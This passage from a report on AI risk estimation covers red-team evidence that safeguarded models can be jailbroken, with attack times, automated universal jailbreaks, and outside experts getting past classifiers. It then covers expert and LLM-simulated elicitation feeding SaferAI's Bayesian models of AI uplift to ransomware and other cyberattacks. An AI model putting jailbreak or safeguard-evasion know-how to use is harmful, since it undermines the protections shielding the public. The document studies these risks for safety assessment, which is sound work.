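But the attempts were far from independent. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, so they made an attempt about every half minute, and most attempts were presumably variations on earlier ones. Suppose 30 people made 6,600 attempts each. If the correlation between one person's attempts were only 0.01, the formula for repeated benchmark runs would reduce the 198,000 attempts to about 3,000 independent ones, and the limit would rise to one in 1,000. If we instead estimate the share of people like these testers who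 could succeed with similar effort, n would be 30 and the limit would be about 10%.

Red-team results depend on who the testers are as well as how many there are. In the bounty programme, nobody found an attack that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Attack methods also improve over time. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that UK AISI developed a more powerful method in February 2026, a month after Anthropic reported its 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak.

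A large automated test has the same problem with independence. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the research organisation FAR.AI combined publicly known jailbreaks and a few of its own into about 1,500 attacks and tried them on four leading models. Two models withstood them all. The formula would put the limit for each at 0.2%, but many of the attacks shared ingredients, and the test excluded attackers who adapt to a refusal. The other two models yielded hundreds of universal jailbreaks at under $300 each in computing costs. A novice in the safety case may have nearly $30,000, so money would hardly be an obstacle to jailbreaking those two models.

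### Unfinished attempts as evidence

Hours are more useful than attempts for the uplift model because E(r) is a time. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. Davies, one of the safety case's researchers, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The talk gives about 5 hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests to the same model, so a figure for one category shouldn't go into the risk model for another.

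When most testers fail, an estimate based only on successful attacks understates how long an attack takes. Testers spent 1,736 hours in total on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. The unsuccessful hours are censored data, like a perfect score on a benchmark, because they show only that success takes longer than the time spent.

Clymer and colleagues extrapolate the testers' curves and don't perform a Bayesian update. The following construction adds one, using standard survival analysis. Suppose that every tester finds a universal jailbreak at a constant rate of λ per hour. A tester who succeeds after t hours contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood, and one who stops after t hours without success contributes e^(−λt). For k successes in a total of H hours, the likelihood is

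λᵏ × e^(−λH)

A gamma distribution is a convenient prior for a rate. Gamma(α, β) has a mean of α/β, and the posterior is Gamma(α + k, β + H). The probability that another tester succeeds within t hours is

1 − ((β + H)/(β + H + t))^(α + k)

The only attack that got all eight questions answered despite the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, which suggests a Gamma(1, 100) prior for the hourly success rate. This prior is deliberately pessimistic because it ignores all the unsuccessful hours on that system. It gives a tester a 50% chance of success within 100 hours. After 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, the posterior is Gamma(1, 1,836), and the chance of success in another 100 hours falls to about 5%. The 95% upper limit for the rate is one success per 613 hours.

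The assumption of a single constant rate makes this result too reassuring. Testers differ in skill, and someone who has run out of ideas after 50 hours may gain little from another 50. If 5% of potential attackers could break the system quickly, 30 testers drawn at random from that population would include no one that capable about 21% of the time, however many hours they worked. A hierarchical model could allow for these differences, but it needs each tester's hours and results, which the published totals don't provide.

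### From testers to attackers

The safety case requires red-teamers who are more competent on average than novice attackers, so that the estimate errs on the side of caution. A distribution for attackers needs a term for this difference in skill, like the correction for testers' skill in the worked example. If a novice takes e^d times as long as an expert, and d has a normal prior with mean 2.3 and standard deviation 0.8, the novice takes about 10 times as long, with a 95% interval from 2 to 48 times.

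Applying this prior to the 7 hours in UK AISI's test gives a median of 70 hours and a range from about 15 to 335 hours, or two days to eight weeks of full-time work. The longer delay would deter many more people. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did but gives no multiplier. An experiment in which novices try to get past safeguards protecting harmless information would narrow the range more than further expert testing would.

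Evading the safeguards may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two evasion methods on a set of difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The uplift model partly accounts for this through its scores between 0 and 1. A better check is an uplift trial in which participants use the jailbroken system. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards includes preliminary results from one.

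Uncertainty about the delay also increases expected harm. In the earlier example, a universal jailbreak that takes exactly one month to find causes $86 million of harm a year. If the search is equally likely to take no time or two months, the average delay is the same, but expected harm rises to about $102 million because removing the delay adds more harm than doubling it prevents. As with uncertain damage in the worked example, the analyst should average the simulated harms rather than calculate harm from the average delay.

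The skill term stops mattering once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, because novices can then copy it. The simplest way to include this is to add a probability q that a jailbreak is freely available when an attacker needs it. Expected harm is then q times the unsafeguarded figure plus (1 − q) times the safeguarded one. With the table's figures of $150 million unsafeguarded and $41 million safeguarded, a q of 5% raises the uplift from $20 million to about $25 million, and a q of 20% raises it to about $42 million. Red-teaming before release provides little evidence about q, which also depends on how many people search for jailbreaks after release, whether they share what they find and how quickly the developer responds.

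## Asking experts what a cyber benchmark score means for attackers

The safety case relies on experts to judge how often attackers would succeed with an unsafeguarded AI system. The research organisation SaferAI, which led the work on the nine cyberattack models mentioned earlier, bases such judgements on the hardest benchmark task an AI system can solve. The experts' answers for tasks of increasing difficulty form a curve, which an analyst can use to estimate attackers' success rate with any system whose benchmark result is known. SaferAI published a small pilot in March 2025 and a larger study in December.

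### The pilot and first solve time

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) focuses on one step of an attack on a large company, in which a cybercrime group develops and deploys malware. It uses tasks from Cybench because each has a first solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. These times range from a few minutes to more than 24 hours, and they were a good guide to which tasks AI systems could solve. When Cybench's creators tested eight models without guidance, most solved some tasks with first solve times below 11 minutes, and none solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes.

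First solve time is still a noisy measure of difficulty. It measures the fastest team's time rather than a typical team's, and the experts pointed out that a task can take a long time because it is tedious or requires obscure knowledge.

The pilot followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a version of the Delphi method. In Delphi, experts make estimates independently, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Under IDEA, the experts discuss their reasoning to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. The researchers combine the revised estimates mathematically.

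Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and nine took part in the two-hour online workshop. The researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, and two others left after the first hour, leaving seven experts for the two easiest tasks and five for the other three. They worked in two separate groups, with 15 minutes per task.

The experts estimated "the probability of success of the malicious actor in creating malware using the LLM", if the task shown "is the hardest task that the LLM can solve". As a baseline, they received the 25% probability of success without AI that professional forecasters had estimated in another study. They had to assume that the attackers had full access to the system's capabilities. An analyst would therefore have to multiply their answers by the probability of getting past any safeguards, which red-team evidence can help estimate.

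The paper publishes the individual estimates. The table shows the means of the revised ones.

| First solve time of the hardest task | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of that time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the probability of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a system that could solve nearly all of Cybench, they put the probability at 40% to 65%.

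The first of these figures soon went out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half by October. The curve can still be used for newer models, because the analyst only has to read it at a different point. But it ends at the hardest task the experts saw, so it doesn't help once systems saturate the benchmark.

### Fitting a curve to opinions

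To estimate the success rate between the five tasks, the researchers fitted a curve by Bayesian interpolation. In a standard version of such a model, the experts' mean estimate yᵢ for task i equals the curve's value f(tᵢ) at first solve time tᵢ plus a normal error with standard deviation sᵢ. The log posterior for a curve is then, up to a constant,

log prior − Σ (yᵢ − f(tᵢ))² / (2sᵢ²)

A prior that favours smooth curves prevents the model from bending to fit every point. The model divides the term for each task by sᵢ², so a task on which the experts disagree influences the curve less.

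The posterior for a curve rarely has a simple formula, so the researchers used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from a distribution by taking a random walk through it. The common Metropolis version starts with one curve and proposes a small random change. It accepts the new curve if its posterior probability is higher, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. After many steps, the share of time spent in each region of possible curves is about equal to that region's posterior probability. The average of the sampled curves gives the estimate, and their spread gives the uncertainty.

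The standard error of the experts' mean is 0.6 percentage points for the easiest task and 8.3 for the hardest. Using these as the values of sᵢ would give the easiest task about 170 times as much weight as the hardest. That weighting is reasonable if the experts' answers vary randomly around the truth. However, they may have agreed about the easiest task mainly because they had all just read the same baseline of 25%, and if that baseline is wrong, all their answers are wrong too.

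The data here are also opinions, so the posterior describes what experts like these think on average. It would become narrower if the researchers asked more experts, even if none of them knew anything about the subject.

### Two groups with two theories

Most of the uncertainty at the hard end of the curve comes from the difference between the groups. Group A reasoned that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skills, so a system that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought Cybench's tasks were isolated puzzles that reveal little about real malware development, which involves many connected problems. Its members also thought few criminals know how to use a language model effectively.

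The discussions may have widened this gap. On the fourth task, one member of group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55%, close to the others' 60%. A member of group B wrote that the discussion was a reason to think more about whether a task was realistic and less about whether it was hard. But the groups had discussed only one task when they made their initial estimates for the second, and those already averaged 43% and 27%, so some of the difference probably existed from the start. Either way, members of the same group influenced each other, so their estimates count as fewer than five independent ones.

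For the hardest task, the overall mean was 58%, but no expert in the workshop gave an estimate within 10 points of that. The three experts in group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and both experts in group B answered 38%. If 500 experts had split in the same proportions, the 95% confidence interval for their mean would still be centred on 58% and would be only about 3 points wide. A risk model should use a mixture of the experts' distributions rather than their mean, because the mixture would keep one peak near 72% and another near 38% however many experts took part.

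In log odds, the five estimates for the hardest task imply a mean uplift δ of 1.46 with a standard deviation of 0.78. The worked example assumed a standard deviation of 0.8 for its invented experts, which is close to the disagreement between the real experts but does not include each expert's own uncertainty. At the worked example's baseline of 10%, group B's mean uplift would raise the success rate to about 17% and group A's to about 46%.

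Murray and colleagues argue that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the experts disagree about what the puzzles show. They recommend tests closer to real attacks, especially uplift trials.

### The nine-expert study

The pilot also showed that the question was too vague. Experts asked how strong the target's defences were, how long the attackers had, and whether the system could solve the task every time or only once. For the December study, Murray and colleagues wrote a more detailed scenario, in which a criminal group at the third of five capability levels attacks small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers call this a convenience sample, and those who agreed may differ from the rest, for instance by being more worried about AI.

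The experts estimated the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the damage per attack and the success rates of the attack steps. For each parameter, the researchers picked whichever of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench, seemed more relevant. In BountyBench, an AI system has to detect, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards to the people who reported them.

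BountyBench has no reliable equivalent of first solve time, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks by difficulty in four ways, such as repeatedly removing the easiest remaining task. They combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its position in each ranking and adds them up. A human expert then checked the order of some tasks. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people into giving attackers access), so the experts had to extrapolate for steps that depend on it.

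The question has the same form as in the pilot, but in the accompanying methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define "hardest" to mean that the system solves the task shown more than nine times out of ten, can also do the easier ones, and usually fails at anything harder. The experts should also consider what else such a system could probably do, not only the skills the task requires.

For each parameter and task, the experts gave four numbers:

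- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- their best guess
- their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest

The IDEA protocol lets experts choose their own confidence level because this seems to make them less overconfident than asking for a fixed interval, such as 90%. This confidence level, the fourth number each expert gives, greatly affects how much uncertainty their range implies. If an expert's uncertainty is roughly normal, a range of 30% to 60% held with 50% confidence implies a standard deviation 2.4 times as large as the same range held with 90% confidence.

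An expert's range should cover uncertainty about the average success rate, not the differences between individual attacks. An expert who is sure that 40% of such attacks succeed should give a very narrow range around 40%, even though nobody can predict whether a particular attack will succeed.

Each expert estimated ten parameters for each of five tasks, making 50 estimates, or 200 numbers, per round, and gave written reasons. After the first round, the experts met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate, and then each made a second set of estimates alone. The methodology paper estimates the commitment at up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. The researchers left out steps with a baseline success rate of 85% or more, partly to save time, since AI could add little to them.

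### What the experts' judgements looked like

An expert who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues has some reason to be less certain. To test whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group, Murray and colleagues calculated each expert's rank correlation between the width of the stated range and how far the best guess was from the group's mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The expert at 0.8 gave wide ranges mostly when far from the group, while the expert at 0.08 was about as certain when alone in a view as when everyone agreed.

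This checks consistency, and the researchers acknowledge that the whole group could be far from the truth. The check uses the width of each expert's range but ignores the fourth number, their stated confidence, so an expert who expressed doubt there gets no credit. For quantities such as damage in dollars, large estimates also tend to have both wide ranges and large distances from the mean, which alone can produce a positive correlation.

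The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also increased with the difficulty of the benchmark task. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas an expert could expect ten times as many attackers. The increase may also reflect real uncertainty about how much very capable systems would change the scale of cybercrime. Much of the disagreement is about parameters that benchmarks and uplift trials hardly measure.

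Even specialists seem to have found the estimates difficult to make. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks. This expert may have concluded that the benchmark was irrelevant to that parameter, or may just have been tired.

The experts' estimates of uplift rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks than across the Cybench tasks. The experts may have considered BountyBench more relevant because it uses real vulnerabilities, or the five tasks chosen from it may have covered a wider range of difficulty.

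### Replacing the experts with language models

SaferAI had nine risk models to fill in, and nine experts needed weeks to complete one of them. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts. They wrote five detailed profiles, such as a leader of teams that test companies' defences, and had Claude answer as each one. They prompted Claude to analyse the benchmark task, set a plausible range, criticise its own estimate and then give a final answer. A human expert reviewed all the resulting uplift values for implausible ones.

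Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the nine real ones on the ransomware scenario. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Simulated estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies its parameters. If the estimates of the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage were each half the human figure, expected harm would be one eighth as large. Small differences in probabilities also compound if they go in the same direction. If the success probability of each of seven steps is 6% lower in relative terms, the attack's overall success rate falls by about 35%.

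The simulated experts also varied less than the humans. Agreement among them is weak evidence, because all five come from the same model and probably share its errors. If those errors had a correlation of 0.8, the five estimates would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for repeated benchmark runs. The low variation could make the final risk estimate look much more certain than it is.

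For some parameters, the simulated experts gave a lower uplift for a harder task. This contradicts the question's premise that the system can also solve all the easier tasks. The model may have based its estimates on how relevant each task was to the attack step, or the researchers' difficulty ranking may have been wrong. The human experts' consistency is not strong evidence of better judgement, because they saw all the tasks at once, which makes it easier to give estimates that rise with difficulty.

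Earlier tests had found that simulated experts' estimates resembled those of the more cautious humans. This offers limited reassurance because the pilot's two groups were 34 points apart on the hardest task, so any estimate close to one group had to be far from the other. Agreement between simulated and human experts also doesn't show that either group's estimates are accurate. Nobody knows the true success rate of ransomware groups with an AI system of a given capability, and humans and language models may both rely on the same public reports. An analyst who added the simulated estimates to a Bayesian model as an independent source would partly count the same evidence twice.

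### Tests with known answers

Researchers can test estimators on related questions that have answers. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities with the reasons for them, having falsified three of the probabilities. The expert objected to all three. In one case, they had changed the estimate from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. This shows that a specialist can notice large errors. But the expert knew that some of the numbers might be false, which a normal reviewer would have no reason to suspect, and the test covered only success rates without AI.

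*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which shares an author, Fritz, with the nine-expert study, tested how well simulated experts could estimate benchmark scores. Panels of five simulated experts saw the published scores of several AI agents on a cyber benchmark, with one score left out, and estimated the missing score. On BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, estimates from panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. Their mean error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

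The panels relied heavily on knowing which agents they were judging. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations within each type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two benchmarks. Restoring the agents' names accounted for most of the recovery. Relying on names is a sensible use of evidence, but it helps less with hypothetical future systems, which have no track record.

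The ranges that the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals. On CyberGym, the error was largest when the missing agent was better than all the agents the panel had seen. Estimating the risk from the next generation of AI systems requires this kind of extrapolation.

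Lorenz and Fritz also had their panels repeat both SaferAI studies, and the panels' answers agreed with the human experts' answers on most parameters. Open-ended counts were again among the parameters that differed most. Lorenz and Fritz traced one consistent gap in the ransomware study to an ambiguity about what the experts should take as given. For example, suppose that 70% of attackers reach a certain step and half of those complete it. The probability of completing the step is 50% if the question assumes that the attacker has reached it, and 35% if it doesn't.

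After the researchers clarified the question, the simulated estimates matched the human ones. Repeating a study with a better question is easier with simulated experts, because reconvening nine specialists would take weeks. But the human experts had answered the original version, and correcting only the questions that produced disagreement will tend to increase agreement whether or not the answers are right.

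These tests make simulated experts more credible as predictors of benchmark scores, but they don't cover the inference from a benchmark score to an attacker's success, which is where the pilot's experts disagreed.

### Weighting experts by their performance

The December study gives all nine experts equal weight. This is simple and hard to manipulate, but it treats an expert with a record of accurate estimates the same as one who is always overconfident. The best-known alternative is the "classical model" that the risk analyst Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Experts first answer calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't, giving their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

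Let pᵢ be these expected shares and sᵢ the shares observed over N questions. The calibration score is

Pr(χ² > 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

where χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This is approximately the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for experts with narrower distributions, so that nobody can earn a large weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight at all.

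Distinguishing good experts from bad ones takes a fair number of questions. Suppose two experts answer 20 questions. The first has 2, 8, 8 and 2 true answers in the four bins, for a calibration score of 0.62. The second, who is more overconfident, has 4, 6, 6 and 4, for a score of 0.006. Even with twice the information score, the second expert would get only about 2% of the combined weight. With ten questions and the same proportions, the calibration scores would be 0.83 and 0.10, a much smaller ratio.

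Performance weighting could have changed the pilot's result substantially. The estimate for the hardest task would have been 41% if the calibration questions had given group B 90% of the weight, and 68% if they had given group A 90%.

Suitable questions for testing the experts are hard to find. Experts could estimate unpublished benchmark scores, which would test their knowledge of AI, or last year's ransomware payments, which would test their knowledge of crime. But someone could do well on both and still be wrong about how benchmark scores relate to attacks. Ideally, experts would estimate the measured effects of AI systems of known capability on people attempting parts of an attack.

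Uplift trials can provide such questions. Before a trial like the one by Aguirre and colleagues is published, experts could predict the completion rates with and without AI for each type of participant and each challenge. Murray and colleagues hope to register these predictions in advance, and think they are probably the least noisy test available. This seems worthwhile, because completion rates in the laboratory trial of novices were far below what experts and forecasters had expected.

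One trial provides only a few results, and they are related, so a good set of questions would need several trials. Such trials can't include state hackers attacking real targets, and they measure only systems that already exist. Data from security companies cover real attackers, and one of SaferAI's models predicts a large enough increase in one kind of ransomware attack for these companies to notice. However, AI systems, defences and criminal habits all change at once, so a prediction could be correct for the wrong reason.

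## Nine cyberattack models built as Bayesian networks

The nine experts' estimates are inputs to a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. This is one of nine cyberattack models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025. Each model produces a probability distribution for the expected annual economic damage from one type of attack, first for attackers without AI and then for attackers who use an AI system with a given benchmark result.

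Companies already estimate cyber risk in monetary terms. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes FAIR, a framework that splits risk into measurable factors and uses Monte Carlo simulation to calculate an expected annual loss. Researchers have proposed adding Bayesian networks to such frameworks. SaferAI's models also make the factors depend on AI benchmark scores.

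The models divide attackers into five levels. Level 1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, level 3 is about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million, and level 5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

| Attack | Attacker level | Target | Total risk with the best AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through phishing | 1 | Small firms, regional banks | Higher (largest increase) |
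| Data theft and extortion | 2 | Data-rich organisations such as schools | Higher |
| Theft and sale of login details | 2 | Small and medium-sized businesses | Higher |
| Denial of service (flooding a website with traffic) | 3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Higher |
| Ransomware | 3 | Small and medium-sized businesses | Higher |
| Ransomware | 3 | Large companies | Lower |
| Power-grid sabotage | 4 | Regional utility | Higher |
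| Power-grid sabotage | 4 | Major utility | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Lower |

The researchers picked only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the seven increases out of nine are not an estimate of how often AI helps cyberattackers in general.

### A baseline for ransomware attacks on small businesses

The attackers in the small-business ransomware model are groups of about ten people who rent their ransomware from a larger criminal operation. The researchers estimated the number of such groups by starting with about 700 renters, known as affiliates, and narrowing them down:

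700 × 1/3 × 40% × 40% × 29% ≈ 10 groups

The four fractions are the share of affiliates that are groups of this size, the share of those that attack businesses of this size, the share that both steal and encrypt data, and the share that break in through a software flaw. Some numbers come from industry surveys, but the total of 700 and the one third are guesses informed by a few published figures, such as the 193 affiliates that LockBit had at its peak.

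For the 5th and 95th percentiles, the researchers repeated the calculation with low and high values for the first three shares and got 1 and 40 groups. All three shares would rarely be so low or so high together. If they varied independently, and each low or high value were a 5th or 95th percentile, the range would be roughly 2.5 to 22. But the calculation also treats the uncertain total of 700 as exact, so the range of 1 to 40 may be about right.

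Data on attempts are even worse, because criminals don't publish their failures. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 for every person involved, probably because it counts each malicious email or scan as an attempt. The researchers instead estimated a group's yearly attempts in three ways. Its working time allows about 150, its past successes imply 350, and the income it needs implies 400. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

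The estimate of 350 attempts per year looks too high. It is based on three or four successes per person per year at a 10% success rate, which gives about 35 attempts per person, multiplied by ten people. But some of the underlying data count successes per affiliate, and an affiliate in this model is a whole group. LockBit's 190 or so affiliates had about 2,500 victims in four years, or about three each per year. If those affiliates were groups, the estimate should be nearer 35 than 350.

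The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 objectives. The researchers kept an objective as a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack. They also left out avoiding detection, because it affects the success of nearly every other step and would otherwise count twice. For the steps that AI might change, the baseline success rates are approximately:

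| Step | Success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Encrypting data | 80% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% |

The first five rates multiply to about 11%. At the most likely values, 10 groups make a total of 2,000 attempts a year, about 220 of them succeed technically, and about 65 victims pay. The researchers assume these groups seek an average ransom of about $100,000, so payments come to roughly $6.5 million a year. That total excludes the victims' recovery costs, which the model estimates separately.

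This implies about 22 technical successes per group per year, several times the LockBit figure. An error in the baseline number of attempts would change the estimated damage in dollars. But the main results are ratios of the risk with AI to the risk without it, and the error would mostly cancel out of these if the experts think of AI's effect in proportion to the baseline.

### From a benchmark score to a successful attack

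The network has a root node for each of two benchmarks, BountyBench and Cybench. Each node's value is the hardest task on that benchmark that the AI system can solve. An arrow runs from one of the two nodes to each uplifted parameter. The researchers generally used BountyBench for parameters that depend on exploiting real software and Cybench for those that involve cryptography or creative use of tools. An analyst who knows an AI system's score fixes the node at the matching task. If the score is uncertain, or if attackers use several systems, the analyst can spread the probability over several tasks.

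The attack's probability of success is again the product of the step probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Murray and colleagues simplify this to

P(success) = ∏ P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

where sᵢ is success at step i and B is the relevant benchmark result. Each step depends only on the one before it. This loses nothing if success at a step implies success at all the earlier ones. An attacker who has gained administrator rights must already have got into the network, so the expert doesn't need to consider that step again.

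These probabilities are enough to calculate the chance that the attack succeeds, but they describe only the path on which every step succeeds. For example, the model includes no estimate of how often attackers who fail to gain administrator rights still encrypt a few machines, because such an attack counts as a failure. An investigator who finds encrypted files therefore can't use the network to calculate the probability that the attackers had administrator rights. The researchers acknowledge that the network is "somewhat underparameterized" and unsuitable for arbitrary inference.

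The models can also split a step into several methods. If the attacker needs all of them, the model multiplies their probabilities. If any one is enough and the attacker can try them all, the formula for two methods is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

If two methods work 50% and 40% of the time and fail independently, at least one of them would work 70% of the time. That combined rate could be as low as 50% if both methods fail against the same well-defended networks.

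### Fitting distributions to the experts' numbers

The researchers treat an expert's best guess as the mode, the most likely value, because elicitation studies suggest that people naturally report it. They then look for a distribution with that mode that matches the expert's range and stated confidence, using beta distributions for probabilities. For example, if an expert's best guess is 60%, with 80% confidence that the answer lies between 45% and 75%, Beta(10, 7) fits well.

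Numbers of actors, attempts and dollars have no natural upper limit, so a standard beta distribution won't work. The researchers use the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched over a range from a to b, with mode m and mean

(a + 4m + b) / 6

The fitting procedure keeps m at the expert's best guess and adjusts a and b until the percentiles match as closely as possible. For the baseline number of groups (1, 10 and 40), the fitted distribution runs from 0 to about 69, with a mean of about 18. For attempts per group (75, 200 and 500), it runs from about 20 to 750, with a mean of about 260. Multiplying the best guesses gives 2,000 attempts a year, which is less than half the expected number of about 4,800 obtained by multiplying the means.

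The simulation avoids this by using the whole distributions. In each run, it takes the benchmark results, picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions and calculates the annual damage. Thousands of runs give a distribution of annual damage.

### Why each run uses a single expert

Suppose one expert puts the success rate of each of two steps at 80% and another puts it at 20%. The attack succeeds 64% of the time by the first expert's estimates and 4% by the second's, for an average of 34%. If the computer picked an expert separately for each step, the average at each step would be 50% and the attack would succeed only 25% of the time.

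The gap grows with the number of steps. With five steps, drawing from one expert at a time gives about 16%, compared with about 3% from mixing the experts. Mixing also produces many combinations that no expert believes, such as AI being very useful at one step and useless at the next.

However, the simulation still draws one expert's parameters independently of each other, which can cause the same error. Suppose a single expert can't decide whether AI is useful in real networks. If it is, each step succeeds 80% of the time, and if it isn't, each succeeds 20% of the time. The expert says 50% when asked about each step alone. The attack's chance of success should again be 34%, but independent draws give 25%.

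SaferAI's researchers have since called the assumption of independent parameters a limitation and mentioned copulas as a possible remedy. A copula joins several distributions into one joint distribution without changing any of them. With the common Gaussian copula, the computer draws correlated normal values, one for each parameter, and converts each to a percentile. It then takes the value at that percentile of the parameter's own distribution. When the draw for one step is high, the draws for correlated steps tend to be high too.

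But someone has to estimate the correlations, and ten parameters have 45 pairs. The researchers weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the harm from bad estimates. It would take less work to give every pair the same correlation and rerun the model with several values. Correlations could have a large effect. If the number of actors and the damage per attack both had lognormal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale, a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms would raise the mean of their product by 65%.

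Some correlations should be negative. Two of the three baseline estimates of attempts come from dividing a number of successes by an assumed 10% success rate. If the true rate were 5%, the same number of successes would imply twice as many attempts. Drawing the two values independently sometimes combines a high success rate with a high number of attempts, which the data on past successes make unlikely.

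Real attackers and defenders also respond to each other. More profitable attacks attract more criminals, but heavy losses make companies spend more on security. A single correlation between parameters would represent these opposing effects poorly.

### Choosing a score for the best systems of late 2025

The researchers ran every model at two levels of AI capability, "state of the art" and "saturated". For the state of the art in October 2025, they had to convert published benchmark scores into the hardest task the AI could solve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 Cybench tasks, so they treated it as able to solve the 20 easiest, which had first solve times of up to 45 minutes. Within that limit, the hardest task the simulated experts had judged had a first solve time of 43 minutes. The human experts had judged fewer tasks, and their hardest within the limit had a first solve time of 11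 minutes.

The rule for BountyBench is odder. The best agent on record, which used OpenAI's o3, had detected five of the flaws when given up to three tries at each. The researchers had ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest, and these five were ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. They added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of easiest tasks whose ranks total no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 total 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The experts had judged a system that can reliably solve every task up to a certain level, which describes this agent poorly.

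The setting for the human experts also contains an inconsistency. The researchers describe the task they chose as 13th in difficulty, just under the limit of 14, but their list of selected tasks ranks it 16th. If the list is correct, following their rule would have meant choosing the task ranked 3rd, and the human experts' estimate for the best systems of late 2025 would probably have been lower.

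### What the models estimate

Total risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine models at the state-of-the-art setting, and it rose further at saturation. Phishing had the largest increase at the state-of-the-art setting. The simulated experts' stated reason was that AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about targets. More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs.

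Human experts estimated uplift for only one of the nine models, small-business ransomware. Their estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts' estimates did, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts' estimates were similarly low for the other eight scenarios, those models understate uplift compared with what human experts would estimate.

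The distribution from the human experts was so skewed that its mean was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values. For a lognormal distribution, this requires the upper end of the 95% interval to be at least about 200 times the lower end. With so much uncertainty, a few extreme runs account for much of the expected damage.

In almost all the models, uncertainty about total risk increased with AI capability. The human experts' distribution also developed a heavier tail, as one would expect given that nobody had yet seen a system that saturated both benchmarks. The tail of the simulated experts' distribution showed no clear trend, which is another reason to doubt their stated uncertainty.

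It is unclear from the paired models whether AI would let attackers take on larger targets. The number of ransomware groups attacking small businesses rose, while the number attacking large companies barely changed. For power-grid sabotage, AI added more attackers at the major utility, but successful attacks increased more at the regional one.

### Why AI appeared to reduce risk in two models

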